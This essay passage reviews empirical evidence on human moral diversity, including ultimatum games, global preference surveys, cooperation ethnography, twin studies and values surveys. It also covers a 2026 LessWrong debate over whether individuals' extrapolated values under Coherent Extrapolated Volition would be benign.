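Some of this is reasonable, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out. A student who thinks every percentage of agreement is equally likely should take their own choice as one piece of evidence. By the standard rule, a person who has seen one "yes" in one trial should expect (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, of others to say yes, which is close to what the students guessed. If the students made a mistake, it was to rely almost entirely on their own choice when they also had years of experience with other people. Yudkowsky's readers are in a similar position when they imagine what humanity would want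 after reflection, because each can directly consult only their own mind.

In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), Kaj Sotala wrote that most people on LessWrong seemed to believe in psychological unity. He argued against it, drawing on Cochran and Harpending's book on recent selection. Cochran and Harpending conceded that humans still share complex mechanisms, so his argument is stronger against the claim that humans have similar values than against the claim that they share a design. A small change in how strongly people feel anger, loyalty or fear could change what they choose.

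### Sharing money in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Students in industrial countries typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below 20%.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people play the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the results in 2001 and 2005. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one of 21 offers, though many were low. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. People did not behave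 as if they cared only about money in any of the societies. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family. In the 2001 analysis, these two factors explained 68% of the differences between societies, although 15 societies are too few for a precise estimate.

The results are strong evidence that experience shapes how people treat each other. They are weaker evidence about values, because an offer also depends on what the proposer expects the other player to reject. A selfish person will offer 50% to someone who rejects anything less, and the smallest possible amount to someone who accepts every offer. Henrich and colleagues also didn't test whether the players would stand by their choices after learning how people play elsewhere and why.

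### Preferences in seventy-six countries

For the Global Preferences Survey, interviewers asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk, altruism, trust, returning favours and punishing unfairness. The economist Armin Falk and colleagues reported in 2018 that differences between countries made up only about 7% to 14% of the variation in each preference. The rest was between people in the same country.

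Some of the variation within countries is error, because people answer carelessly or understand a question differently. If 12% of the variation lay between countries and 40% of the total was error, the countries' share of the real variation would be 12/60, or 20%. Even so, most of the disagreement CEV would have to deal with is between people in the same country. The survey doesn't support the idea that each nation has its own kind of mind, but it also doesn't show that humans are nearly alike in altruism or patience. Nor can it distinguish preferences that people endorse from those they would rather not have, as when someone who always spends their wages at once may wish to be more patient.

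### The morals of cooperation

The best evidence for common values comes from ethnography. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched the records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting others' property. In 961 of the 962 judgements they found, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid.

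In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies, for a total of 256, by having a computer count words associated with each of the seven behaviours in records of those societies. They again found most of the seven morals in most societies, in every region of the world. Counting words is cruder than reading, but the counts agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand coding.

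So people nearly everywhere approve of the same kinds of cooperation, which is better evidence of similar values than Brown's list of universals. But the studies don't show how people choose when two of these morals conflict, such as when an official could give a job to his brother or to a better candidate. The own-child problem also applies to groups, since two armies can both admire loyalty and courage, but each is loyal to its own side.

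The fact that these morals are universal now doesn't guarantee that they would survive reflection. People who learned why they defer to superiors might decide to stop. Others might keep a rule but apply it to far more people, as when someone comes to think of all humanity as their group.

### Moral differences between twins

According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, moral judgements rest on several evolved concerns, originally listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People differ in how much weight they give each. If those differences are partly genetic, they may be harder to remove by argument than differences that come from false beliefs.

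Twin studies disagree about how heritable moral concerns are. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found little evidence of heritability in Australian twins, and the same person's scores often changed considerably over time. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2023) combined two samples totaling 2,020 people and used a method that separates lasting differences from errors in single answers. They estimated heritability at 49% for a general concern with care and fairness, and at 66% for a general concern with loyalty, authority and purity. Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers handled unreliable questionnaires.

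Even the higher heritability estimates are compatible with a shared design, because heritability concerns differences between people. Nor do they mean that the differences would persist after reflection. A person who feels strong disgust for partly genetic reasons may decide on reflection that disgust is a bad guide to right and wrong, while another person with the same feeling may decide to trust it. Researchers can use twin studies to suggest where a moral difference came from, but not to predict which decision a person will make.

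### Forty years of moving apart

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey to compare 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. On average, countries' values moved apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries grew more different from the rest. For example, the share of Australians who said it was important for children to learn obedience fell from about four in ten to under a fifth by the latest survey, while the share of Pakistanis rose from a third to about half. If more knowledge and more contact with other peoples made values agree, one might have expected some convergence over this period. Neighbouring countries did become more similar.

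This counts against the simple view that modern life makes everyone's values converge. It is weaker evidence about whether reflection would make them converge, because these populations didn't learn the same things or consider the same arguments, and their incomes, governments and news also differed. Some of the gaps could be temporary, if countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds, but that wouldn't explain a case like obedience, where two countries moved in opposite directions.

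Two other kinds of evidence come a little closer to reflection. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five political issues with balanced information. Their views on policy became less polarised than those of a comparison group. But professional philosophers have spent years on moral arguments and remain divided. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 32% of them favoured theories based on duties, 31% theories based on consequences and 37% theories based on virtues. People who defend different theories often agree about particular cases, so these figures overstate how much they disagree about what to do. Both a weekend and a career are also much shorter than the centuries of learning that CEV imagines.

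### Would a dictator's values improve?

No study can measure the values people would hold after full reflection, so people argue about them from examples. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), Oliver Habryka asked what someone widely regarded as evil would want if they had unlimited resources, no rivals to fear and as much knowledge and wisdom as they chose. He expected that most people in this position, including most dictators, would create a world full of flourishing beings. He left open whether humans would agree with one another after reflection, and claimed only that a future shaped by almost any human's reflective values would be much better than an empty universe or a future shaped by inhuman values.

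He argued that dictators do many terrible things to stay in power, so they might stop once nobody could threaten them. They also have friends and people they love. He thought large-scale suffering was unlikely as a side effect, because the most efficient way to produce meat, for example, would not involve an animal that can feel. A vengeful ruler might torture his actual enemies forever, but he would have little reason to create trillions of new people to torture.

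Thane Ruthenis replied that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that cruelty might survive reflection. A believer who learned that God doesn't exist might still think that a just world contains a hell. Sotala described a person who hates Bob so intensely that no amount of pain is enough. This person would realise that reflection might weaken the hatred and so reduce Bob's suffering, and would take care to reflect in a way that preserved the hatred. Habryka thought that most people would see this as a dysfunction and want to be rid of it. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the possibility that a ruler might never reflect on his values at all, because people dislike changing their minds. Habryka answered that someone as competent as Putin would probably choose to become more intelligent over the centuries, though he found stagnation more plausible for some other people. Another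 commenter pointed out that a person can become more intelligent without questioning what they want.

A reply published in May, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, argues that the result may depend on the order in which a person gains knowledge and gains control over their own mind. If Hitler first learned that Jews had not caused the evils he blamed on them, his hatred might lose its basis. If he first gained the power to edit himself, he might make the hatred permanent before learning anything that could weaken it. A commenter answered that making the hatred permanent would turn a means into an end, which makes no sense. That is a good answer if Hitler hated Jews only because of what he thought they had done, but not if he had also come to enjoy feeling superior.

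The order problem makes it even harder to infer shared values from a shared design. If one person can reach two different stable sets of values, two people with identical minds could also reach different ones. Another commenter noted that the 2004 proposal allows for this. Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for unpredictability in what a person would want. The AI would consider the possible results and give less weight to wishes that varied between them. This prevents the AI from picking one result arbitrarily, but it also leaves less for people to agree on.

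The reply gives a guess of 5% to 50% for the share of people who would still want others to suffer for its own sake after reflection. Commenters suggested about 1%, or less than 5%. None of these numbers is based on data, and nobody in the exchange had an exact definition of "reflection". One commenter on Habryka's post wrote that Yudkowsky now "seemingly disavows" psychological unity. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky expects some people to prefer, on reflection, that nothing existed, because they hate suffering much more than they like flourishing.

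How much these estimates matter depends on whose wishes an AI follows. If it obeys one ruler, a 5% chance of lasting cruelty in that ruler is a 5% chance of disaster for everybody. Under CEV as Yudkowsky first described it, if 5% of people were cruel, they would need many other people's support to get what they wanted, and their potential victims would need much less support to stop them.
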